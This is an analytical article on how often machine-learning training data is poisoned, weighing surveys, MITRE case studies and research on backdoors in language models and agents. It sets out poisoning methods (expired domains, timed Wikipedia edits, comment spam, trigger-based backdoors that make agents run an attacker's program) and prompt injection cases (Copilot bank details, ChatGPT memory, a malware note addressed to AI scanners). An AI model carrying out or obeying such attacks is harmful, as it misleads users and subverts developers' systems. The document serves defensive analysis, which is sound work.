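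A more serious limitation is that the study included only pages the detector was uncertain about. The detector would have classified a well-made adversarial example as harmless with high confidence, so the sample would have excluded it. The study therefore shows that crude tricks are common among attacks that partly fool the detector, but it provides much less evidence about attacks that fool it completely.

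People also disagree about what to call the tricks. The same case appears in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates. MITRE describes the pages as adversarial examples, while Apruzzese and colleagues think they have little in common with calculated adversarial examples. According to MITRE, the altered logos fooled one part of the detector, but other parts still flagged the pages.

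Facebook's defence against spam also has several layers, and Apruzzese and colleagues describe four. The first looks for automation, such as scripts and bots. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, which most academic attacks target. Even a perfectly calculated image doesn't help a spammer whose account Facebook has already blocked. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and they may get different responses to identical posts. The first three layers should also hinder crude poisoning, because someone who wants to send thousands of false reports needs thousands of working accounts.

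### The economic argument

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attack is likely if it would bring the attacker a large benefit at a low cost. The defender then decides whether the risk justifies paying for a countermeasure. If blurring a logo gets a phishing page past a company's defences, the phisher has no reason to pay for a more sophisticated attack, and the company has little reason to defend against one.

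Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point on Twitter in 2022. He said that building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark takes more resources than calculating an adversarial example. MITRE notes that attackers could do the calculation with free research software such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. So if attackers avoid these methods, it probably isn't because the mathematics is too hard for them.

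Researchers can easily misjudge how much effort an attack takes, as a 2021 contest showed. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but still looked the same to a person. Four teams managed all ten, and the organizers ranked them by how many times they had queried the detectors. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries, and the fourth-placed team needed 9,982. Papers often measure an attacker's effort by counting queries too. But the third-placed contestant, who worked alone and used 608 queries, had finished by day 12, whereas the winners made their last submission on day 42. A criminal who had to pay wages might well prefer the third-placed method. The gap in working time is probably smaller than it looks, since the winners waited to see how others were doing.

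Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 27% didn't mention economics and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

Apruzzese and colleagues state that all three of their main case studies concern evasion, so applying their conclusion to poisoning is an inference, although there are good reasons to make it. A poisoner has to get data into the training set, wait for the next retraining and hope that the effect survives, whereas someone attempting evasion can send an altered email today. They also point out that real attackers don't want a poisoned dataset for its own sake, but might use one to get something past a detector. If evasion already achieves that, the economic argument predicts very little poisoning of any kind.

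However, evasion can't achieve some goals, such as making a spam filter block a competitor's email or making a company's chatbot insult its users. Poisoning may also be the easiest method for insiders such as labelling staff. One respondent in the survey by Grosse and colleagues said that labelling staff may have sabotaged their work.

### Documented cases of poisoning

The public cases fit the prediction that poisoners use crude methods. The table lists four of the best-known cases. The details of Tay and VirusTotal come from MITRE, and the details of the other two come from Bursztein.

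| Case | What attackers altered, and how | Who | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Conversations the chatbot learned from, through coordinated abusive tweets | Users of the message board 4chan | Tay posted abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours |
| CNN's mobile app, 2017 | App-store ratings, through thousands of one-star reviews | 4chan users | None given |
| Gmail, late 2017 to early 2018 | Labels, by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam" | Advanced spammer groups | None given |
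| VirusTotal, about 2020 | A shared collection of malware, by uploading many variants of one ransomware file | Unknown | Several security vendors labelled the variants as ransomware, although most wouldn't run |

Tay, the most famous case, was probably training-data poisoning, though some of its notorious tweets may have had nothing to do with training. The chatbot had a "repeat after me" function that made it repeat whatever a user told it to, which didn't require the model to learn anything. MITRE also reports that Tay began to use abusive language unprompted with innocent users, which suggests learning. But MITRE doesn't separate the repeated messages from the rest, or explain how and when Tay's model was updated.

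Attacks on Gmail's spam filter are the clearest example of deliberate attempts to change what a model learns. Bursztein wrote that Google saw such attempts regularly and that some of the most advanced spammer groups were behind them. If skilled attackers with a strong financial motive chose to submit false reports in bulk, that is good evidence for the economic argument.

Bursztein also classifies the campaign against CNN's app as poisoning. Under the definition used for the other cases, the campaign counts only if the app stores trained a model on the ratings, because a ranking that just averages the stars has no training data to poison.

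The VirusTotal case is less clear than it first appears. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed unusually many reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived on VirusTotal within a short time, all with the same creation time and with code that was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used metame, a simple free tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce variants of a single file. Vendors mistook broken files for working ransomware, and MITRE doesn't report that any real ransomware got through as a result.

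It is also unclear whether the uploader wanted to corrupt the vendors' models or was just testing the tool. MITRE states that the variants poisoned the data that "the ML model(s)" used, but names no model and gives no reference for the case. The entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, is based on MITRE's, so it adds no independent support. Tay similarly appears in MITRE's catalogue, AVID and the AI Incident Database. Adding up the entries in all three would count the same few events several times.

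Later research suggests that a deliberate attack of this sort could work. In an academic demonstration, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small malicious-looking patterns to harmless programs, which caused antivirus software to label the programs as malware. A detector trained on those labels would learn to reject harmless software.

None of the four cases has both a clear intention to poison a model and a measured effect on what it learned. The Gmail attempts were clearly deliberate but had no reported effect, while Tay did obvious damage, though how it happened is partly uncertain.

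### Recent cases

The July 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue contains 68 case studies. It labels 50 as exercises, in which researchers demonstrated an attack, and 18 as incidents. Judging by their descriptions, only two of the incidents, Tay and VirusTotal, involved altered training data. The catalogue includes only selected cases, so these numbers don't measure how common poisoning is. Still, a clear case from 2025 or 2026 would have been an obvious one to include, and neither incident is that recent.

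Seven of the incidents date from 2025 or later, and most of them resemble ordinary cybercrime. Attackers hid malicious code in model files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Someone published a fake connector for the email service Postmark that secretly copied users' emails to the attacker. MITRE calls this connector "poisoned", although no model was trained on it. In another case, a malware developer included a note asking any AI scanner to reply that it had found no malware. The researchers who discovered the malware tried the note on several models, and it didn't work.

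Security companies sometimes describe a demonstration as if it were an attack. Trend Micro writes that a case it submitted to MITRE is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" on an AI model in the cloud, but MITRE labels it an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers had found more than 8,000 badly protected online repositories of packaged software, about 70% of which let outsiders make changes. Some of the packages contained AI models. The weakness was real, but MITRE's account describes what an attacker could have done and doesn't mention anyone doing it. An attacker would also have been changing finished models rather than their training data.

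Many of MITRE's newer exercises target the information a language model reads while in use. In 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity sent an email containing false bank details to a user of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. When the user asked how to pay a supplier, the assistant retrieved the email and gave the attacker's bank account number. Another researcher hid instructions in a shared document, which caused ChatGPT to save false facts in its memory and use them in later conversations.

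Neither attack changed the model, so deleting the email or the saved memory would undo the attack. But a planted email works without any retraining, which is a great advantage for the attacker. The economic argument therefore suggests that criminals who want to mislead a company's AI assistant will target its documents and memory long before its training data.

False articles on the web could affect a language model through its training data or through web search. In 2025, researchers suspected that the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, was publishing partly to influence AI models. The method would be about as crude as mass false reports, since it involves publishing a lot of text and hoping that developers collect it. But a chatbot with web search can repeat an article it has just found, even if it was never trained on it. To show that the articles had poisoned the training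 data, investigators would at least need to get the same false claim from the model with web search turned off. Even then, the model might have learned the claim from somewhere else. The strongest test would be to train a similar model without the articles, which few people outside the largest AI companies could afford.

### Gartner's forecast

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2020 prediction by the research firm Gartner that "by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks" would involve training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. If Gartner meant the calculated attacks in academic papers, the prediction was almost certainly far too high. About 2% of the uncertain pages that the researchers inspected in July 2022 looked like possible adversarial examples. If the uninspected half was similar, there were about 200 such pages among hundreds of thousands, or at most 0.1%. This estimate leaves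 out any pages that fooled the detector completely, but it would take a vast number of them to bring the share near 30%.

Gartner's forecast looks more plausible under a broader definition of an adversarial example, as any input altered to fool a model. Disguised malware and emails filled with reputable web addresses would then count, and attacks of that kind are extremely common. Gartner may also have meant only attacks on AI systems, which would make 30% a much less dramatic claim.

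Either way, the forecast can't show how common poisoning was expected to be, because it combined three kinds of attack. It could have come true even if almost none of the attacks involved poisoning.

### Does the lack of cases mean that the risk is low?

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society) argues that most companies have no immediate need for "robust" models, meaning models that can resist deliberate attacks. These models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

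They compare the two kinds of model by multiplying the probability of each error by its cost. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, and a share p of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. A robust model handles attacks as well as any other input but is less accurate overall by z. If all errors cost the same and the robust model costs no more to train, it is worth having only if z is smaller than A × p. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, A × p is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model would have to be more than 94.05% accurate. If an attack costs much more than an ordinary error, as it might for a bank, a robust model becomes more attractive.

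This calculation concerns evasion. Raff and colleagues rate the possible damage from poisoning as large, but they put its probability at about zero for the average company, and therefore the risk at about zero. They call poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system. They call it "impractical" for attackers with full knowledge, because someone with that much access could probably do harm more easily in another way.

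They also propose a fairly cheap defence. A company can digitally sign each training example together with its label, so that it can detect any later tampering and return to an earlier version if necessary. They acknowledge that an attacker could still alter examples before anyone labels them, or get a job as a labeller. Signatures would also have done little to protect Gmail, because the attackers' false reports were themselves the labels.

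The weakest step in the argument is setting the probability at "about zero". Raff and colleagues say that the values in their table come partly from their own judgement, and a small probability can matter a great deal when the cost is large. Their model also fits poisoning badly because it counts attacks as a share of inputs, whereas one successful poisoning can spoil the poisoned model's answers to many inputs.

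They looked for real cases and found no poisoning by attackers with partial or little knowledge. But they excluded attacks carried out by hand, such as Tay, and cases in MITRE's catalogue that lacked another detailed source. The second rule would exclude VirusTotal, so their selection left out the only two poisoning incidents in the catalogue. Of the two cases they list under poisoning, one is an evasion attack that uses a hat with a printed pattern to confuse facial recognition. The other is a leak of data and code from the facial recognition company Clearview AI, in which nobody is known to have altered anything. Excluding attacks done by hand is reasonable for a paper about whether companies need robust models, but it is a poor way to estimate how often poisoning happens because, if the economic argument is right, most poisoners will work by hand or with simple tools.

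In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on answers from its model Claude. MITRE lists this as an incident. It contradicts another judgement by Raff and colleagues, who doubted that anyone would bother to steal a model by querying it, because building one would be easier. Model stealing tied for last place in the 2022 questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues, yet this case is far larger and better documented than any known case of poisoning.

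The usual reply to arguments from missing evidence is that undetected attacks leave no record. This objection is stronger for poisoning than for evasion. Someone who loses money to a phishing page will often complain, and an investigator can then look at the page. A poisoned model may seem to work normally, and even if it misbehaves, the company may blame accidental errors in the data.

The lack of public reports is weaker evidence that attacks are rare if few attacks would become public. If victims notice and report 1 in 100 subtle poisoning attacks, there is a 37% chance that none would have been reported after 100 attacks, and a 5% chance after 300. If victims report 1 in 10, the chance falls to about 5% after only 28 attacks. The lack of reports therefore makes thousands of subtle attacks unlikely at either rate, but a few dozen could easily have gone unreported at the lower one.

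The reply doesn't help explain the 26% victim rate in IO's survey. Those respondents said their businesses had experienced poisoning, so they must have believed they had detected it. If they were right, the lack of public accounts would mean that hundreds of companies in one sample had kept quiet about it.

Attackers also leave traces. Bursztein showed advertisements for services that test malware against antivirus programs, and a black-market discussion of how to use Google against a competitor. If criminals were regularly selling calculated poisoning attacks, researchers who watch these markets would probably have seen some offers. But governments don't advertise, and a spy who had planted a backdoor would have good reason to use it rarely.

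Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, organizations such as banks where a successful attack would pay very well, and companies whose models many other businesses use. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix their easier weaknesses. A government attacking one of these targets could afford the calculation and would want to keep the result secret, so these organizations should take little reassurance from the economic argument or the shortage of public cases.

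## Can outsiders reach the training data that companies use?

Outsiders can rarely alter a company's training data directly. But many companies copy some of that data from public sources, and many build on models that another organization trained.

In the 2022 questionnaire, respondents who called poisoning irrelevant most often said that nobody outside the company could touch the data. Researchers can check this claim by examining how companies collect and store data, without relying on anyone's sense of how dangerous poisoning is. If the claim is true of most companies, poisoning might still deserve a high rank for impact, but hardly for likelihood.

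### What third parties can access

Grosse and colleagues ran a second survey, which asked 271 practitioners what third parties could access rather than what worried them. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 and presented the results at a leading security conference in August 2024. Each respondent answered for a single AI project. About half had models in production, and a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. The team excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey covers companies that build or adapt models and provides little evidence about those that only buy them.

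Of the 271 respondents, 71.6% said that third parties couldn't access their training data and 6.6% said that third parties could. Most of the others seem to have skipped the question, so about 92% of those who answered reported closed data. Practitioners who dismissed poisoning because outsiders couldn't access their training data were therefore probably describing their own systems correctly.

The survey also shows how poisoning compares with other attacks. The percentages in the table are shares of the whole sample, including people who left questions blank.

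| Attack | What a third party must be able to do | Systems that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Access the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, without seeing inside the model | Submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |

Outsiders could attempt evasion on about five times as many of these systems as they could try to poison. If practitioners ranked attacks by ease of access, poisoning would therefore be near the bottom, but it had the highest average rating in the 2022 questionnaire.

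The backdoor figure is lower than the poisoning figure because it requires the attacker to plant the backdoor and later submit an input containing the trigger. Some backdoors don't need that second step, since an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary users will type themselves.

Respondents with more experience in AI security were no more or less likely to have open training data, so greater exposure probably doesn't explain why the course-takers in the earlier survey were more worried.

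### Closed data from open sources

If a company copies a dataset from the web and then restricts access to it, the dataset still contains anything an attacker had already put on those web pages. Grosse and colleagues therefore also asked what fraction of the training data came from public sources.

Among respondents with closed data, 47.1% used no data from public sources. Another 42% took at least 1% of their data from such sources, including 10% who took more than three-quarters. These percentages fit a group of 121 people, not the 194 who make up 71.6% of the sample, probably because they leave out respondents who chose "under access control" rather than "not accessible at all". So for a large minority, outsiders could not access the stored training data but could access some of the sources it came from.

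The next table compares the whole sample with published research. The paper counts come mainly from the review by Cinà and colleagues, who recorded how much of the training data each attack altered.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this much | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Practitioners with this much public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
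| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |

Another 20.7% of practitioners didn't answer. The last two figures are upper limits because the questionnaire's options didn't match the categories used for the papers. The options jumped from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so someone with 20% public data had no correct answer to choose. Together, the two groups make up at most 28.6% of the sample.

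Most poisoning papers assumed that an attacker could alter 10–30% of the data. This was the least common situation among the practitioners surveyed, whose companies tended to have either very little public data or a great deal. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research has overestimated what attackers can do.

An attack that requires control of 5% of the training data could reach companies that take at least 5% of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues put the share of practitioners with that much public data at 40.6%. The table's "under 10%" row, at 20.4%, is easy to mistake for this share, but it leaves out a company with 60% public data, which the attack could reach, and includes one with 2%, which it couldn't. Grosse and colleagues don't show how they calculated the 40.6%, but it would fit if about 12% of the sample had between 5% and 10% public data and the remaining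 28.6% had more or didn't know.

The same reasoning slightly weakens the criticism of the research. An attack that requires control of 20% of the training data could still work against a company whose data is 80% public, even though it would be useless against one whose data is 3% public.

Even 40.6% is probably too high for an attack of this size, because the public share of a dataset is only an upper limit on what an attacker could change. An outsider can post on a forum but can't easily alter a government's weather records. If exactly 5% of a company's data is public, the attacker would have to control every public source it uses. The company might also remove suspicious records, which the survey didn't ask about. On the other hand, these figures leave out tampering by employees.

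### How to get into a public dataset

Using public data exposes a company to poisoning only if an attacker can insert data into the sources it collects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated two cheap ways to do this.

One attack exploits the way many large image datasets are distributed, as lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have expired, so an attacker can buy them and put different images at the listed addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

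Carlini and colleagues also tested whether poisoning such a small share could do any damage. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in the way they wanted 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains and recorded who requested images from them. They returned only error messages, but over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

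The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but AI developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia takes on a published schedule and in a predictable order. An attacker can work out when the snapshot will reach a given article and edit the article just beforehand, so that the snapshot includes the edit before volunteers undo it.

Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets for signs of an expired-domain attack and found none, which fits the small number of documented poisoning cases. They also warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. The maintainers of six adopted the recommended defence, a digital fingerprint for each image that reveals whether it has changed. Three similar datasets released later in 2023 had no such protection.

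### Does an attacker need a share of the data or a number of examples?

Some attacks on language models can succeed without the attacker controlling a certain percentage of the training set. A company therefore can't assume it is safe from these attacks just because it trains on little public data.

If a poisoning attack requires a certain share of the training data, it is possible only when the attacker can influence at least that share, however large the dataset. If it requires a fixed number of examples, it is possible whenever the attacker can influence that many, even if they are a tiny share of the data. Suppose a company has a million training examples, and an attacker can influence only the 1% that come from public sources. The company is safe from an attack that needs 10% of the data. But if 250 examples were enough, the 10,000 public ones would be 40 times as many as the attacker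 needed.

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. As is usual, larger models got more training text, and the largest got more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

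The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

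Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained a trigger. With between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. If attackers had to poison a fixed share of the data, as was previously assumed, an attack that took 90 examples in the smaller dataset would have taken 9,000 in the larger one.

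### Where the fixed number stops working

The rule doesn't apply to every model. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 100 junk messages raised the spam score of "invoice" from 0.1 to about 0.53. With 100 times as much ordinary mail in the training set, they would have raised it only to about 0.11. This is probably because "invoice" also appears in plenty of ordinary mail, which outweighs the attacker's messages. A rare trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so extra clean data doesn't contradict what the model learns about it.

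More than half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues worked with models that take between 10 and 1,000 pieces of information per example, such as the columns of a customer record. Experiments on language models are a weak guide to how many poisoned records it would take to corrupt these practitioners' models. A fixed number of poisoned records is also less informative for a company with a small dataset, because 250 records are 2.5% of a dataset of 10,000.

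Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour in AI agents that work through a computer's command line. Whenever an agent saw a trigger, it was supposed to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a language model first learns, and then used clean data to train the models to act as agents.

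In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, the agents never issued the command. With 2,500 documents, a model with 4 billion parameters issued it on 1.4% of prompts, given 32 tries at each. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, or roughly 500,000 documents, the figure reached 92.7% for the most effective trigger. The attack therefore needed far more than 250 documents to work reliably. At intermediate levels, neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the text predicted success well. With 50,000 documents, the same kind of trigger worked on 20.8% of prompts in a model with 1.7 billion parameters but on only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. These were single runs, so chance may explain much of the difference.

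It is also uncertain whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into a product. Souly and colleagues didn't test this for the gibberish attack, but they did for their German backdoor, by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In a model poisoned during pretraining, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. But that training directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about a backdoor might never include the right examples. Hu and colleagues planted a harmful command, and when the poison was plentiful, clean training didn't remove it and at first made the model issue it more often. With the most effective trigger, their largest model issued the command on about 30% of prompts after pretraining and on more than 90% after the first stage of clean training, which taught it the format in which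 it would receive requests. The rate changed little in the two later stages and stayed above 90%.

A third finding also makes small percentages less reassuring. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of a language model to speak only German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and fine-tuning the original model on them alone had no effect. But when the team added 100,000 clean lists from requests without that name, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

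Clarke and colleagues propose that the poisoned examples alone gave the model no way to tell whether the German went with the name or with number lists in general. The clean lists showed that number lists didn't call for German, which left the name as the cue. The effect required both clean data of the same kind as the poison and a minimum number of poisoned examples. But someone checking the lists by hand would have seen only numbers, and a company that tested a suspicious batch of data on its own could find it harmless, add it to a larger dataset and end up with a backdoor.

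### Which companies should be less reassured

The fixed number matters most to developers who train large language models on text from the web. Their datasets are so large that even a tiny accessible share contains far more than 250 documents. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on someone else's website would end up in such a dataset. They multiplied three probabilities:

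- 3.4% of the pages in a large public web archive had a comment section.
- 71.9% of simulated comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that one open developer uses to remove poor text.

The result is 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get poison into 250 training documents. Most of those pages don't accept comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,000, which an automated spammer could easily do.

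This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues tested simulated comments rather than posting real ones, and many sites require registration or remove spam. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 word fragments. There is no evidence that 250 comments that short would be enough. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. When they trained models to favour one brand over another, clean instruction training removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, their largest model initially favoured the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but this gap fell to less than 3 points after the instruction training.

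Companies that fine-tune a model have to worry about both the model's original training data and the data they add. They control the data they add, and an attacker who could reach it might need fewer than 100 examples. This data is usually private, so access is still the main obstacle. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might reach it through the outside contractors who often supply it, but note that researchers have studied this route less than web data. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on customers' conversations or ratings is more exposed, since any customer can contribute.

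The other dataset belongs to whoever trained the original model. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no such models. A practitioner who fine-tunes a third-party model could truthfully say that outsiders can't access the company's data and still be working with a poisoned model. Clean fine-tuning may weaken an inherited backdoor, but Hu and colleagues' results show that a company can't rely on it.

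A company that only buys a finished model has no training data for outsiders to reach, so its exposure depends on the supplier. Testing the model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the harmful command without the trigger. The most effective trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker wouldn't need access to the buyer's system. The buyer can limit the damage by restricting which commands an agent may run and requiring a person to approve risky ones.

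The original reason for dismissing poisoning is strongest for a company that trains a model from scratch on records it produced itself, such as readings from its own machines. The research on expired domains, web comments and fixed numbers of poisoned documents doesn't show how an outsider could reach that data. The company would still have to consider its own staff and anyone who could influence the records before it collected them.

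## How far can the rankings be trusted?

The rankings are good evidence that many practitioners take poisoning seriously, but weak evidence that it worries them more than any other attack on models. Poisoning's lead in the 2020 interviews is small enough to be due to chance, and grouping similar attacks almost eliminates it. The 26% victim rate from IO depends heavily on how many respondents said yes by mistake. Practitioners' open answers, reasons and accounts of who can reach their data are more reliable.

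### Could chance explain the lead?

Another 28 organizations might have given the Microsoft interviewers quite different answers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95% of random samples. Ten of the 28 organizations picked data poisoning (36%), with an interval of about 21% to 54%. Six picked model stealing (21%), with an interval of about 10% to 40%.

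These ranges overlap a lot, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether poisoning really leads. A more direct test is to treat the 16 picks the two attacks got between them as coin tosses, which is reasonable if we assume that organizations in general are evenly split between the two. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, 14,893 contain at least ten heads and another 14,893 contain at least ten tails. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time.

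The organizations clearly weren't choosing at random, though. If all 28 had picked randomly from the eleven attacks, the chance of at least one attack getting ten or more picks would be about 1 in 800. So poisoning was a popular answer, but it's uncertain whether it was the most popular. With the same percentages, the team would have needed a little over 100 organizations for poisoning's lead over model stealing to be statistically significant by the usual test.

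The confidence interval assumes a random sample, but Kumar and colleagues interviewed only organizations with fairly mature machine-learning work, and ten of the 28 were cybersecurity companies. Ten organizations chose poisoning. If seven of those were cybersecurity companies, then 3 of the other 18 organizations (17%) chose it. If three were, then 7 of the other 18 (39%) did. Cybersecurity companies are a tiny part of the economy, so the share for industry as a whole could be near either figure, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error.

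Like the picks, the breakdown by industry adds up to 29 organizations. The study may have included a 29th organization that the text leaves out, or the team may have counted one organization twice in both tables. Either way, poisoning's share would fall only from 36% to 34%.

### What happens when the options change?

When respondents must choose one attack from a list, an attack with one broad entry has an advantage over attacks split across several entries. The next table groups the picks by the attacker's goal and leaves out the five attacks that nobody chose.

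| Group | Attacks | Picks |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with training | Poisoning (10), backdoored ML (4) | 14 |
| Theft and loss of privacy | Model stealing (6), model inversion (4), membership inference (3) | 13 |
| Fooling a model in use | Adversarial examples (2) | 2 |

Poisoning leads model stealing by four picks, but when the attacks are grouped, tampering leads theft and privacy by only one. Other groupings reverse the order. Counting backdoors as a supplier problem would put theft and privacy first, by 13 picks to 10. A company deciding whether to limit queries to its model might group all attacks that use queries and inputs, which would lead tampering by 15 picks to 14. If the list had split poisoning into false data from outsiders and sabotage by staff, and each had received five picks, model stealing would have come first with six.

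None of these is the correct ranking. An organization that picked membership inference because it holds patient records may not care about model stealing, so adding up first choices isn't the same as asking people to choose between groups. But which attack ranks first evidently depends on how someone divided the list. The divisions weren't always clear, either. Kumar and colleagues cite the same research paper as an example of both backdoored models and supply chain attacks, yet backdoors got four picks and supply chain attacks got none.

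The order of the options may matter too. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults who had signed up to answer surveys for small rewards. The survey software varied the order of the answers on 13 questions. On average, the most affected answer to each question gained 7 percentage points from coming early. Among 28 organizations, 7 points is about two picks. If two organizations had picked model stealing instead of poisoning, the two threats would have tied at eight picks each.

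People talking to an interviewer are probably more attentive than people clicking through a survey for a reward. When Mercer removed respondents who had failed honesty checks, the average effect fell to 3 points, or about one pick. Kumar and colleagues don't say in what order they went through the attacks, so nobody can tell which attack the order would have favoured.

### How mistaken answers inflate a victim rate

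The main weakness of IO's 26% figure is that poisoning may be rare, and surveys tend to overestimate how common rare events are. The figure isn't based on a small sample or a forced choice.

The public health researcher David Hemenway made this argument in 1997 about surveys of Americans who had used a gun in self-defence. In an example from the National Academies' *The Use of Firearms to Defend Against Criminals*, 10 people in a sample of 1,000 have really used a gun this way, so 990 people can wrongly say yes and only 10 can wrongly say no. Even if mistakes are equally likely in both groups, they push the total up. Florêncio and Herley (2011) make the same point about online crime in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. If 1% of people are victims and 1% habitually lie, up to half of the reported cases could be invented.

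The relationship is simple:

observed rate = true rate + (1 − true rate) × false-yes rate

The false-yes rate is the share of unaffected companies that report an incident anyway. In the 2022 questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues, 2 of 139 respondents, or 1.4%, described poisoning. If that were the true rate among IO's 3,001 respondents, about 43 companies would have had a real case. About 780 reported one, so roughly 737 of the 2,958 unaffected companies would have had to say yes, a false-yes rate of 25%.

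The 1.4% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 0.4% to 5%. Another nine respondents gave replies too vague to classify. Even if all nine had suffered poisoning, the rate would be 11 in 139, or about 8%. At that rate, a fifth of IO's unaffected companies would still have had to answer yes to produce IO's survey result.

Mercer's results suggest that carelessness and dishonesty alone wouldn't produce a false-yes rate of 20% or 25%. The Pew survey contained four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. For the other two questions, 8% and 9% answered yes. If IO's survey had a false-yes rate between 6% and 10%, its 26% would correspond to a true rate between 18% and 21%, which is still very high.

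The rate could be higher in IO's survey for two reasons. First, people who answer surveys for money have an incentive to claim whatever background the researchers want. Mercer suspects this is why the Pew checks flagged so many supposedly young or Hispanic respondents. Researchers also seek out security managers, so some respondents may falsely claim that job. Second, IO names the polling firm in its press release but doesn't explain how the firm found 3,001 security managers or confirmed their jobs.

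The other reason is that even a conscientious manager could misunderstand "AI data poisoning", unlike Pew's trap questions, which Pew designed so that an attentive person couldn't get them wrong.

Some of IO's other results suggest that respondents said yes readily. Ninety-six percent said they planned to invest in threat detection based on generative AI, 95% in AI governance and 94% in tools for detecting deepfakes. Those plans may be real, but questions that nearly everyone answers the same way do little to distinguish one company from another.

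### A check against official figures

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) offers a useful comparison, although it doesn't report poisoning separately. It found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Phishing affected 38% of businesses and ransomware 1%, compared with 30% and 19% in IO's survey.

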